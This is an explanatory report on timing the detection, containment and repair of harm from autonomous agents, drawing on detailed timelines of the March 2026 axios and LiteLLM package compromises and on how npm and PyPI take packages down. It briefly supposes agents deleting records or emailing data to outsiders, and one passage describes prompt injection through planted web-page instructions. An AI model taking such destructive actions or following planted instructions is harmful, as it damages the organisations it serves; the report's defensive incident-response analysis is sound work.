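# Detecting and reversing harm from autonomous software agents

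## The stages of an incident and how each is timed

Autonomous software agents are programs that choose and carry out actions on other computer systems without a person directing each step. Companies use them to write and run code, manage databases and answer customers. If an agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, it can delete records or leak data within seconds. People then have to notice the damage, stop it and undo what they can. These tasks take different amounts of time, and some damage becomes permanent before they are finished. Most of the terms for measuring these times come from incident response, the branch of computer security that deals with failures after they happen.

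### Agents, tokens and packages

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plans and instructions in ordinary language. The model affects the outside world through tool calls, each of which is a request by the agent to an outside system, such as to run a command, send a message or delete a file. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) point out in *AIR* that the effects of these calls accumulate over many steps, so a series of actions that each look harmless can cause harm.

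To use a system, an agent usually presents an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Whoever holds the token has its permissions until it expires or someone revokes it. Cutting off a misbehaving agent often means revoking its tokens.

Some of the best evidence on the timing of harm and its removal concerns software packages, which are reusable pieces of code that developers include in their programs. Developers download packages from public services called registries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Many downloads happen without human involvement. In an automated build, a server fetches the packages a program needs, then assembles and tests the program, often after every change to its code. Build servers often hold access tokens, which a malicious package can steal once it runs.

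### Five marks on one timeline

An incident has five moments worth recording. The right-hand column of the table shows them for an invented case in which an agent deletes a company's customer records.

| Mark | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | The agent does the damage | 10:00, the agent deletes the table |
| Detection | Someone able to respond, or a system that alerts them, recognises the action as harmful | 10:05, an alert fires |
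| Containment | Further harm stops | 10:20, staff cut the agent's access |
| Repair | Responders finish repairing what they can | 14:00, staff restore the table from a backup |
| Point of no return | Repair to an acceptable degree stops being possible | Midnight, the last backup expires |

These marks define four durations. Detection latency is the time from the harmful action to its detection, here five minutes. Remediation latency is the time from detection until responders have stopped the harm and repaired its effects as far as they can, here three hours and 55 minutes. Response time is the sum of the two, here four hours. The reversal window is the time after the action during which its effects can still be undone to an acceptable degree, here the 14 hours from 10:00 to midnight.

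The condition for a recoverable incident is that response time must not exceed the reversal window:

detection latency + remediation latency ≤ reversal window

The invented company meets this condition with ten hours to spare. The condition also sets a deadline for detection. The backup expires at midnight, so a repair that takes three hours and 55 minutes has to start by 20:05. An alert at 21:00 would be too late, because the repair would run until 00:55, unless staff first suspended the backup's expiry and so moved the point of no return.

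Containment falls within remediation latency, but its time is worth recording separately. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident. It distinguishes containment from eradication, which includes steps such as deleting malware and disabling breached accounts, and from recovery, which returns systems to normal operation. In the invented case, the agent still had access for twenty minutes after the deletion. If it had deleted a second table at 10:15, that deletion would have been timed separately, starting at 10:15.

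Stopping the agent at 10:20 did not bring the table back, and restoring the table may not repair everything that depended on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agent safety research, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing an object and repairing that object's "descendants". If a billing program had read the customer table at 11:00, found nothing and cancelled the day's invoices, restoring the table at 14:00 would not have brought the invoices back, so the repair mark would belong after 14:00.

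Repair can take two forms. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, such as a backup. A compensating action, such as a refund after a wrong charge, offsets an action that cannot be erased. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions partway through a task, distinguishes actions that can be reversed exactly, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions that allow neither. It also argues that only different tools or workflows, not a better model or prompt, can make the harder kinds easy to undo.

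The words "to an acceptable degree" leave room for judgement. If the backup dates from 02:00, the restored table lacks eight hours of changes. A company that can re-enter them from its order emails may call this a full recovery, while a hospital might not. The reversal window has no definite length until someone decides what counts as acceptable.

### When the window closes at once

In a variant of this incident, the agent also emails the customer table to an outsider at 10:00. The alert, containment and restoration happen at the same times as before. The company has its table back at 14:00, but the outsider still has a copy.

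*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted upon the changed state. The backup satisfies the first requirement, and the staff's own permissions satisfy the second. The email violates the third as soon as it arrives, because no backup can undo a disclosure. For the leak, the point of no return therefore moves from midnight to 10:00, and the reversal window shrinks to zero, so even detection within one second would have been too late.

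One incident can have several effects with different windows, so the deletion keeps its fourteen-hour window. The company can undo the whole incident only if it acts within the shortest one. Waghmare and Sufi use the same logic in their five-level scale of reversibility, where an action's worst effect sets its level. Sending content to outsiders ranks at the irreversible end, even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

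*POLAR* (2026) uses a similar rule in a system that scores an agent's tool calls for reversibility and rejects those that score too low. An action that is reversible only within a bound gets its full weight if the bound holds in the state being examined, and zero otherwise. An external side effect scores zero in every state. In these terms, the deleted table is reversible within a bound, and the email is an external side effect.

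After a leak, responders can still stop further emails, warn the customers and change any passwords the table contained. A fast response is worth having because these steps limit the consequences, but they do not reverse the leak. Only a check before 10:00 could have kept the table private.

### Why published times are hard to compare

Many organisations publish a "time to detect" or a "time to remediate", but these figures can't be put straight into the condition, partly because they may not be measured between the same marks. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a study of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and 60 more to contain it. The 60 days exclude recovery, which IBM treats separately. About 65% of the organisations said they had not yet fully recovered, and of those that had, 76% needed more than 100 days. IBM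 also defines recovery more broadly than the repair mark does, since it includes paying fines and regaining customers' confidence. Using the 60 days as remediation latency would therefore underestimate it, probably by a lot.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's own investigations in 2025, gives a median dwell time of 14 days. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays on a network undetected, so it excludes containment and repair. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, an article on IBM's report of the same name, gives a mean time to identify a breach of 183 days, about thirteen times as long.

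Both figures can be right, because one is a median and the other a mean, and the two firms study different cases. Ransomware attackers, for example, tend to reveal the intrusion because they want to be paid. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

Outages follow yet another convention. *Incident Metrics*, a page in the public handbook of the software company GitLab, measures the time from when customers first feel the impact to when staff have mitigated it. This is closer to response time than to remediation latency. If nobody recorded when the impact started, the calculation uses the time when staff declared the incident instead. That leaves out most or all of the detection latency, so the missing record makes the figure look better. GitLab calls the result MTTR, where the M usually stands for "mean", but it reports a median.

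Even a careful definition leaves room for doubt about when an incident began or ended. A speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution calls the duration of incidents "fuzzy on both ends". The time of detection can be unclear too, because, as Nelson and colleagues note, staff often need further analysis to tell whether an adverse event is an incident. If the 10:05 alert had reported only "unusual database activity", and an analyst had needed until 10:30 to recognise a wrongful deletion, a company that counts the alert as detection would log a latency of five minutes, while one that counts the analyst's recognition would log thirty.

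Averaging is another problem, because a few incidents last far longer than the rest and dominate the mean. Mandiant's median of 14 days covers a set of investigations in which espionage cases had a median of 122 days, and cases involving one stealthy piece of malware, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393. *MTTR* (2024), an essay on a blog about system failures, argues that trends in mean repair time carry no useful information. It assumes, based on the author's belief about incidents in general, that incident durations follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are common enough to dominate an average. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, reaches a less sweeping conclusion with firmer support. It uses simulations and statistical analysis to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

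Suppose an organisation responds to nine incidents in one hour each and to a tenth incident in 1,000 hours. Its mean response time is about 101 hours and its median is one hour. If the reversal window is 24 hours, the organisation succeeds nine times out of ten. Judging by the mean, a reader would think it always fails, and judging by the median, that it always succeeds. The relevant measure is the share of incidents with response times inside the window, which neither average gives.

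Medians have a further drawback, which is that they do not add up. Take three incidents:

| Incident | Detection latency | Remediation latency | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| B | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| C | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The median detection latency and the median remediation latency are each one hour, yet the median response time is eleven hours. Adding two published medians can therefore give a badly wrong total. Testing the condition properly requires the times of individual incidents, with all the marks recorded for each.

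### What package incidents can and cannot stand in for

Incidents involving malicious packages come closer to that standard than most. A registry records when each version of a package appeared, often to the minute. Removing a package usually leaves a public trace, and the security companies that find malicious packages often publish their own timelines. There are also a great many of these cases, but still few detailed public accounts of damage by AI agents.

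These marks apply fairly well to malicious packages. Publication is the harmful action, the first report that the package is malicious is detection, and takedown, meaning any step by which the registry stops offering the package, is containment. Repair is harder to time because it happens on the machines of everyone who installed the package and seldom enters the public record. The starting mark also needs some care, because a malicious package harms nobody until someone installs it. For a victim who installs it five hours after publication, the incident starts five hours later than it does for the registry.

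The larger weakness of the analogy is that whoever publishes a malicious package intends harm and has reason to hide it. Mandiant also describes ransomware groups that deliberately shorten the reversal window by seeking out and deleting their victims' backups. Attackers can also move quickly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off of the access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

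An agent that deletes something by mistake may have no reason to conceal it, although it can also destroy a backup by accident. Figures for human staff suggest that errors come to light somewhat sooner than attacks. In IBM's 2025 data, organisations took a mean of 162 days to identify breaches that began with an insider's error and 194 days for those that began with a malicious insider. The difference is modest, and IBM cautions that its sample does not support statistical inference, but the data suggest that innocent mistakes can also go unnoticed for months.

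Agents' errors are also harder to recognise because whether an action is safe often depends on intent and context, which Xiao and colleagues list among the reasons ordinary incident response transfers poorly to agents. Code that steals passwords is wrong in any package, but deleting a customer table may be exactly what the user asked for. Standard definitions of an incident can also miss such errors. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition under which an incident either endangers information or systems "without lawful authority" or breaches a law or policy. An agent that deletes the wrong table with a valid token had permission to delete tables, so the deletion may not count as an incident unless a policy forbade it.

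Some agent incidents are attacks rather than mistakes. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads and follows them carries out the attack, much as a build server does when it runs a malicious package. The chance of detection differs, though, because researchers anywhere can download and inspect a suspicious package, while an agent's actions usually take place inside one organisation's systems, where detection depends on that organisation's monitoring.

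## How quickly malicious packages are noticed and removed

After an attacker publishes a malicious package, three times matter: when an automated scanner flags it, when a person reports it to someone who can act, and when the registry removes it. Only removal stops everyone from downloading the package, and it can come hours after the flag. Short accounts of an attack often don't distinguish these times and say only that somebody caught the package "within minutes".

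Two attacks on very popular packages in March 2026 have unusually detailed timelines. In each, the malicious code was available for roughly two and a half to three hours.

### The axios attack by the clock

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. An attacker took over the npm account of its lead maintainer and published two malicious versions. The attacker added a dependency, a second package that npm installs automatically with axios, and left the axios code itself unchanged. The dependency, plain-crypto-js, ran a script during installation that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

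In the table below, the times given to the second come from Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers. The times of the collaborator's response and the removals come from the maintainer's post-mortem, which Openwall (2026) reproduces in a mailing-list archive. The time of the post on X comes from eSentire, another monitoring firm.

| Time (UTC) | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
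| 30 March, 23:59:12 | Publication | The attacker publishes the malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:05:41 | Automated flag | A scanner run by the company Socket flags plain-crypto-js as malware |
| 00:21:58 | Publication | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:23:27 | Harm | Malware runs on a computer that Huntress monitors, 89 seconds later |
| 01:00:57 | Publication | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, for users of the older branch |
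| 01:38 | Human report | An axios collaborator proposes marking the versions as unsafe and contacts npm |
| 01:46 | Human report | A researcher at the security firm Elastic raises the alarm on X |
| 03:15 | Removal | npm removes both axios versions |
| 03:29 | Removal | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

The scanner took six and a half minutes to flag the malicious dependency, and Socket (2026) gives the same two timestamps. No axios user was at risk yet, because the first compromised axios version appeared sixteen minutes after the flag. All the harmful code was in the dependency, so if npm had removed that package within those sixteen minutes, axios 1.14.1 would have had no malware to install.

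The flag came six minutes after plain-crypto-js was published and almost eighteen minutes before the first recorded infection. That infection occurred 89 seconds after the publication of axios 1.14.1, which was released later than plain-crypto-js. A table in VentureBeat puts the six-minute and 89-second figures side by side, which makes the infection seem to have come first.

That infection was probably not the first anywhere. Developers and build servers download some version of axios about 100 million times a week, or 10,000 times a minute, and Huntress sees only its own customers. eSentire recorded its earliest infection at 00:25 and had 19 affected customers, most of them infected within the first hour. StepSecurity, which monitors build servers, saw the malware contact the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command. Huntress counted at least 135 machines that contacted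 the server before the exposure ended.

### From flag to removal

Socket's flag could protect customers who had Socket screen their downloads, but only npm could remove the package for everyone. The earliest contact with npm in these timelines was at about 01:38, an hour and a half after the flag.

*Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) describes how StepSecurity responded on the evening a malicious version of axios appeared. The company's automated analysis rejected the version immediately and paged an engineer, who compared the alert with network alerts from build servers and read the code. The team then searched social media and other security companies' blogs for earlier warnings. Finding none, it alerted its paying customers, published a warning, opened an issue on the axios project's GitHub page and reported the packages to npm. The attacker, who also controlled the maintainer's GitHub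 account, deleted the issue. StepSecurity kept reposting it, and the attacker deleted it about twenty times in all.

Others responded slowly for different reasons. An analyst at Huntress noticed the same suspicious program on several customers' machines at 01:49, about 85 minutes after the first infection the firm recorded. The axios collaborator who responded first had fewer permissions than the hijacked account, so they could not revoke the attacker's access and had to turn to npm (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). The lead maintainer did not reply in public until about four hours after the first malicious release, when the packages were already gone.

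Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* quotes a post on X by Joe Desimone, who leads a technical team at Elastic: "Need someone from npmjs security team to dm me NOW". His public plea suggests that even specialists lacked a quick private way to reach npm's staff.

If the collaborator's message was the first report npm received, people took about 1 hour 16 minutes to report axios 1.14.1 after it was published, and npm then took about 1 hour 37 minutes to remove it. An earlier report, perhaps from a scanning company, would make the first period shorter and the second longer.

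### Where the axios timelines disagree

The published accounts match closely on when the attacker published each package and when Socket flagged the dependency, plain-crypto-js, but they differ on when the axios versions were removed. The post-mortem and Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) both give about 03:15, while eSentire gives 03:25 and Huntress about 03:30. Tenable also records that npm placed a security hold on plain-crypto-js at 03:25, so some of the later times may refer to the dependency instead. Depending on the source, axios 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 8 minutes, a difference of little practical importance.

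The human report is much harder to date. According to the post-mortem, community members were filing issues around 01:00. SC Media's *Axios npm supply chain attack* puts StepSecurity's report to the maintainers at 8 p.m. Pacific time (03:00 UTC), 15 minutes before removal. GitHub's numbering offers a partial check, because issues and proposed changes share one rising sequence. Tafani-Dereeper identifies two of StepSecurity's deleted issues as numbers 10597 and 10601, and the collaborator's proposal of 01:38 is number 10591, so StepSecurity must have filed these two after 01:38. Other people may have filed issues earlier.

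Huntress calls a post from Socket the first public alarm. A Huntress employee shared that post internally at 02:56, but Desimone's post had appeared 70 minutes earlier.

Claims about how quickly automated systems flag packages also need careful reading. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* (2026) says the company's own flag, at 01:04, came "within minutes". It came three minutes after the attacker published axios 0.30.4 but 42 minutes after axios 1.14.1.

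### LiteLLM and unpinned installs

Earlier in March 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many language models in the same way. The malware collected passwords and other credentials from each machine that installed it. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that hosted the package, the first report of the malware arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, which hid it from installers.

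| Stage | axios 1.14.1 | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to human report | about 1 h 16 min | 1 h 19 min |
| Human report to removal or quarantine | about 1 h 37 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Total exposure | about 2 h 53 min | 2 h 32 min |

PyPI's two stages add up to a minute less than its total, presumably because of rounding. The two columns are similar partly by luck, given the doubt about the axios report, but in both cases the registry took about as long to respond as the report took to arrive. PyPI's account gives no time for any automated flag on LiteLLM, so it is unclear whether a scanner was ahead of the users here too. A poisoned release of another Python package, Telnyx, took longer, at 3 hours 42 minutes from upload to quarantine.

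PyPI also counted downloads, which makes it possible to estimate what each minute of delay cost. Users and build servers downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes:

119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute

LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, which PyPI averages to about 1,700 a minute. The poisoned versions were installed at about 46% of that rate, and PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. Unpinned installs take the newest version available, so they fetched a poisoned version from the moment the attacker uploaded one, while pinned installs name an exact version and would have kept fetching an older, clean release.

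The estimate is rough because the normal rate is a weekly average that includes nights and weekends, so an attack during busy hours would make the unpinned share look too high. The 119,000 downloads are also not a count of victims, since one build server may fetch the same package many times a day and security companies download packages to inspect them. Even so, the figure shows that a new version of a popular package spreads quickly because many systems install it without anyone deciding to upgrade. Here, close to half of the normal traffic moved to the new version this way, which left hardly any time between publication and harm.

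If downloads came evenly, about 62,000 happened before anyone told PyPI, and about 56,000 between then and the quarantine. An instant response to the first report would therefore have prevented a little under half of the downloads. Preventing the rest would have required an earlier report or a rule that made installers wait before accepting new versions.

### Registry-wide figures

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a well-known one. Attacks on famous packages are comparatively rare. PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. About 160 reports took longer than a day, and the most complex took up to four days. LiteLLM was quarantined 72 minutes after the report, which is within the faster two thirds by that standard.

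These percentages measure PyPI's handling of reports. They leave out the time a package spent online before anyone reported it, which for LiteLLM was more than half of the exposure. PyPI's earlier *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) charted the time before and after a report separately for packages that the registry removed in 2024. It found that the total time online was falling, from months and days to hours and minutes. The charts excluded nights and weekends because PyPI had no round-the-clock response team, so they reflect its performance under the best conditions. Even so, one report took 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, across the Fourth of July holiday weekend.

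The share of cases that PyPI closed within a day barely changed between the two accounts, from "over 90%" to 92%, although the earlier figure covers all issues and may include more than malware. The workload has probably grown since. PyPI received 130,000 new projects in 2025, about 360 a day, and was receiving 700 to 800 a day by April 2026, according to its LiteLLM report. It may now take longer to handle cases than it did in 2025.

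*On Good Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the best collection of data on how long malicious releases stay online, from publication to removal. It reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of established packages on npm or PyPI. The incidents involve 41 malicious releases, including those of axios, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours, and 36 of the 41 were gone within a day. None whose removal time is known lasted longer than 2.5 days.

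Only 17 of the removal times are exact. Another 20 are upper bounds, meaning that the release disappeared before the stated time, so the true median may be below 3.1 hours. Three more are inferred and one is unknown. Counting by release also gives more weight to incidents with many malicious releases, such as the attack on the packages coa and rc, which had nine. Counting by incident gives a similar result. In 10 of the 12 incidents, every malicious release was gone within a day.

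Santos-Grueiro also provides an npm-wide comparison based on 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 compromised packages. Since npm's removal times are not generally available, the study instead uses the time until someone published a security advisory about each version.

| Data | Period measured | Within 1 day | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, reports in 2025 | Report to handling | 92% | All within 4 days |
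| Santos-Grueiro, 41 releases | Publication to removal | 88% | 98% within 7 days, one unknown |
| Santos-Grueiro, 4,229 npm versions | Publication to advisory | 76% | 83% within 7 days, 90% within 30 |

The npm-wide data have a much longer tail than the 12 reconstructed incidents. Of the 4,229 versions, about 1,000 had no advisory after a day, and about 400 had none after a month. Some of the difference arises because advisories often follow removal and so overstate how long a version was available. The packages also come from only 33 incidents, many of them from a few large campaigns, so one slow set of advisories could shift the percentages noticeably. A longer tail is still plausible, because the reconstructed incidents were all well documented. People tend to document attacks on packages they care about, and those attacks are probably noticed sooner.

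### A later attack without install scripts

An attack on 14 July 2026 suggests that scanners will not always catch malware within six minutes. The target was AsyncAPI, a set of npm packages for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) reports that the attacker took over the project's automated release process and used it to publish five poisoned versions within about ninety minutes. Because the versions came through the normal process, they carried valid certificates of origin. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, whereas the axios malware ran during installation, so scanners that look mainly for suspicious install scripts would have missed it.

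The first three poisoned versions appeared at about 07:10 UTC. The poisoned version with the widest reach, a stable release of the package @asyncapi/specs, followed at 08:30:09, and Microsoft saw its first download nineteen minutes later, at 08:49:22. That is slower than the 89 seconds for axios, but each figure reflects only the earliest case that a single company observed. Microsoft's timeline does not include a removal time, so the attack cannot be added to the comparison of total exposure.

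An attacker can publish new malicious versions faster than a registry typically removes the earlier ones. If npm had taken as long as PyPI did with LiteLLM, it would have removed the first three packages at about 09:42, more than an hour after the last and most dangerous version became available. The axios attacker also published a second version 39 minutes after the first. To stop either attack completely, someone would have had to recognise the first release as malicious and block the publisher while the attacker was still working.

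### Packages with few watchers

The popularity of axios and LiteLLM helps explain why responders found the attacks on them so quickly. Several security companies scan new versions of popular packages and monitor machines that install them. LiteLLM had so many users that 13 of them sent reports to PyPI during or soon after the attack. A little-known package has far fewer people who might notice a problem.

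*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions an extreme example. A package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service appeared on PyPI in March 2021, and nobody exposed it until November 2024. It was available for about three years and eight months, more than 10,000 times as long as the poisoned LiteLLM versions. In that time it was downloaded 37,100 times, an average of 28 a day, a total that would have taken 47 minutes at LiteLLM's rate.

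The obscure package was discovered after 37,100 downloads, fewer than the roughly 62,000 people and machines that had downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM versions before the first report. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and a large share of an obscure package's downloads may come from automated copying rather than from users. But the comparison fits the simple explanation that detection depends on how many chances people have had to notice a problem. Those chances may take years to accumulate for an obscure package, compared with an hour or two for a popular one.

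Popularity does not guarantee quick removal, however. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, five releases are not known to have been removed within a day, including the one with no known removal time. Four are versions of eslint-config-prettier, a widely used add-on for checking the style of JavaScript code, and the fifth is a version of @rspack/core, a tool for assembling web applications.

Automated scanning could make fame matter less, because a scanner can examine an obscure package as easily as a famous one. Toda and Mori built a scanner that uses several language models together, and tested it on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. It missed eight of the malicious ones, wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones and took a median of four and a half minutes per package. At that speed, checking 750 new PyPI projects would take about 56 hours of computing, so three servers could keep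 up with a day's arrivals. Checking only new projects would still miss attacks like those on LiteLLM, which came as new versions of an existing project. A scanner that checks only new uploads would also never recheck a package it had missed in 2021.

Few people can see the actions of an agent working inside one company, so detecting its errors is probably more like detecting malware in an obscure package than in a popular one. If the agent alters records that staff seldom open, the error may go unnoticed for a long time, even if staff could correct it quickly once they found it.

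All of these statistics are also biased towards speed, because they leave out malicious packages that nobody has detected. Handling times also exclude the time before a package is reported. If PyPI removed the credential-stealing package within four hours of the report in November 2024, the package would count as a fast case, even though it had been online for years. Before that month, it would not have appeared in the figures at all.

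## How package registries take software down

When someone reports a malicious package, the registry's staff review the report, block or delete the package, and publish a notice. On PyPI this work is usually quick, and most of the delay comes from waiting for one of the few people with permission to act. PyPI has shortened the wait by letting some reports take effect before its staff read them.

### From report to removal on PyPI

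Anyone with a PyPI account can report a project through a form on the project's page. PyPI's *Reporting a security issue* asks for an explanation and a link to the suspicious lines of code, so a reviewer can check the claim without searching the whole package. Some security researchers, whom PyPI calls observers, can also send reports directly from their own software. Reports go to the registry rather than the project's maintainers. That would have helped in the axios attack, where the hijacker kept deleting warnings from the project's GitHub page.

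A PyPI administrator then decides whether the report is correct. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) describes how four administrators, most of them volunteers, did this from a shared email address. One would read the message, inspect the code and the owner's history, usually delete the project, and reply to the reporter. Reports waited overnight and at weekends, and the administrators occasionally overlooked one. After PyPI moved to a shared inbox that assigns each report to someone, the proportion of reports answered within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, although the 80% figure covers only 31 conversations.

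Most decisions take little time. According to PyPI's 2024 review, more than 95% of the issues it resolved within a day took under a minute to handle. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports in about a year, or roughly eight a day. At a minute each, they would take less than ten minutes a day. Difficult cases take much longer, but ordinary reports wait because nobody with authority to act is available when they arrive. Durbin (2025), then PyPI's director of infrastructure, listed four staff who support the registry, only one of whom, Mike Fiedler, was a safety and security engineer.

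More volunteers might not shorten this queue. A reply in the forum thread *Malware Triage Volunteer Opportunities?* says that administrators would still want to check each report for false positives. Almost all reports are valid, so volunteers would also filter out very few.

Once an administrator confirms the malware, PyPI usually deletes the project and often bars anyone from reusing its name. A hijacked project needs more work because most of it is legitimate. After the LiteLLM attack, Fiedler cancelled the stolen tokens, froze the affected accounts, deleted the two malicious releases and helped the maintainers regain access, according to the *PSF Meeting Minutes for April 8, 2026* (2026) from the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI.

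PyPI also published a security advisory about LiteLLM, which served as the notice to users. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, people who report malware may get an email about the outcome, usually within a couple of business days. People who installed the package get no such email, because PyPI does not require an account for downloads and so has no list of people to warn.

### What an installer sees afterwards

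Registries have several ways to discourage or prevent the use of a package. These methods differ in who can use them, how completely they block installation, and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Action | Who can take it | What an installer gets | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation (npm) | Owner | The package, with a warning | Yes |
| Yanking (PyPI) | Owner | An older version, unless the user named the yanked one exactly | Yes |
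| Quarantine (PyPI) | Administrator or automatic system | Nothing | Yes, by an administrator |
| Full removal (PyPI) | Owner or administrator | Nothing | Rarely in practice |
| Security placeholder (npm) | npm staff | A harmless package of the same name | Only by npm staff |
| Unpublishing (npm) | Owner, under conditions | Nothing | No |

Yanking suits a release with an accidental bug. PyPI (2025) describes it as a soft deletion, because installers skip a yanked release when choosing a version but still download it for anyone who has pinned it. If the LiteLLM maintainers had only yanked the poisoned versions, new unpinned installs would have gone back to a clean release, but a build server that had pinned a poisoned version during the attack would have kept downloading it.

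Full removal closes that gap, and PyPI lets owners do it themselves. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that PyPI would reject any filename that had been used before, so an owner who deletes a file needs a new version number to upload a corrected one.

Yanking a version has different effects on different registries. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, projects that have already recorded a yanked version can still download it, as on PyPI. On RubyGems, nobody can install a yanked version. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, does not let publishers delete or change a released version, so an owner who discovers malware has to ask the registry's staff for help.

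### Unpublishing on npm

npm restricts owners more than PyPI does because a sudden removal can break other people's software. In 2016 a developer unpublished left-pad, a tiny package on which many others depended, and builds failed around the world. InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016) reports the rules that followed. Owners could unpublish versions less than 24 hours old, but for anything older they had to contact npm's support staff, who would refuse if other packages depended on it. If every version went, npm would put a placeholder under the package's name.

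npm now gives owners 72 hours to unpublish a new package, provided that no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, an owner can still unpublish if the package meets three conditions:

- no other package in the public registry depends on it;
- it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week;
- it has a single owner or maintainer.

npm (2020) introduced these conditions so that owners could handle common requests without waiting for support staff. The download limit offers some protection to users whom the registry cannot otherwise see. A company may use a package only in private software, which does not appear in the registry as a dependent. npm used an invented consultancy in this position to explain its 2016 policy. In that example, npm kept the package available with a warning, which gave the consultancy time to publish its own copy.

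Unpublishing a version from npm is permanent, and the owner can never reuse its version number. An owner who unpublishes every version of a package must wait 24 hours before publishing it again. If a package does not qualify for unpublishing, npm recommends deprecating it, which shows a warning at each download but does not stop the installation.

Under these rules, the owner of a popular package cannot withdraw a malicious version without npm's help. Many packages depend on axios, so its maintainers could not have unpublished the poisoned versions even with full control of their account. They could have added a warning, but automated builds would probably have ignored it. Only npm's staff could stop the downloads. The rules protect users from a careless or angry owner, but they also make npm's response time more important during an attack.

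### Quarantine as a reversible first step

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* calls such removals "pretty much irrevocable". Staff can reconstruct some of the deleted records, but the work is slow and difficult, and they do it only in catastrophes. PyPI had only one full-time security employee, and Fiedler thought that asking the volunteer administrators for more hours was unsustainable.

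Fiedler's solution was quarantine, which blocks installation but preserves the project. It works as a state machine, in which a project is always in one of a few defined states and can move between them only in set ways.

| State | What PyPI does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Offers the project to installers | Quarantined |
| Quarantined | Hides it from installers and blocks changes by its owner | Cleared or deleted |
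| Cleared | Offers it again | Quarantined again, though rarely |
| Deleted | Removes the project and its files | None in ordinary practice |

Administrators can move a project between these states from a phone, since many reports arrive at night or on holidays. The ban on changes by the owner is also useful because hijackers often publish several malicious versions in a row. The standard in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* requires a registry to refuse new uploads to a quarantined project.

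Between August 2024 and the publication of Fiedler's account later that year, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They cleared one and deleted the others. The cleared project contained deliberately unreadable code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed the violation after PyPI contacted them. Because only one project was cleared, the administrators were probably still quarantining only those they were almost sure about. Quarantine let them act quickly from a phone, but they made little use of the freedom it gave them to act on doubtful reports.

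That freedom is the main advantage of a reversible response. Let *p* be the probability that a report is correct, *H* the harm that malware would do while staff completed a full check, and *C* the cost of acting against a harmless project. Acting immediately is better than waiting when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

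Suppose, for illustration, that waiting to act on a harmful project would cause 10 units of harm. If wrongly deleting a project would cause 190 units, administrators should be more than 95% sure before they delete it. If wrongly quarantining it for a few hours would cause 10 units, they need to be only 50% sure. A response that staff can undo has a lower *C* (the harm from using it wrongly), so it needs less evidence. Staff can usually act sooner as a result, because weak evidence tends to arrive before proof.

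A mistaken quarantine still does some harm, especially to a popular project. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, so quarantining the whole project by mistake would block around 100,000 installs in an hour. The original design made this worse by hiding every version, including clean ones. Fiedler had considered quarantining single releases but put it off because malware in established projects was then rare.

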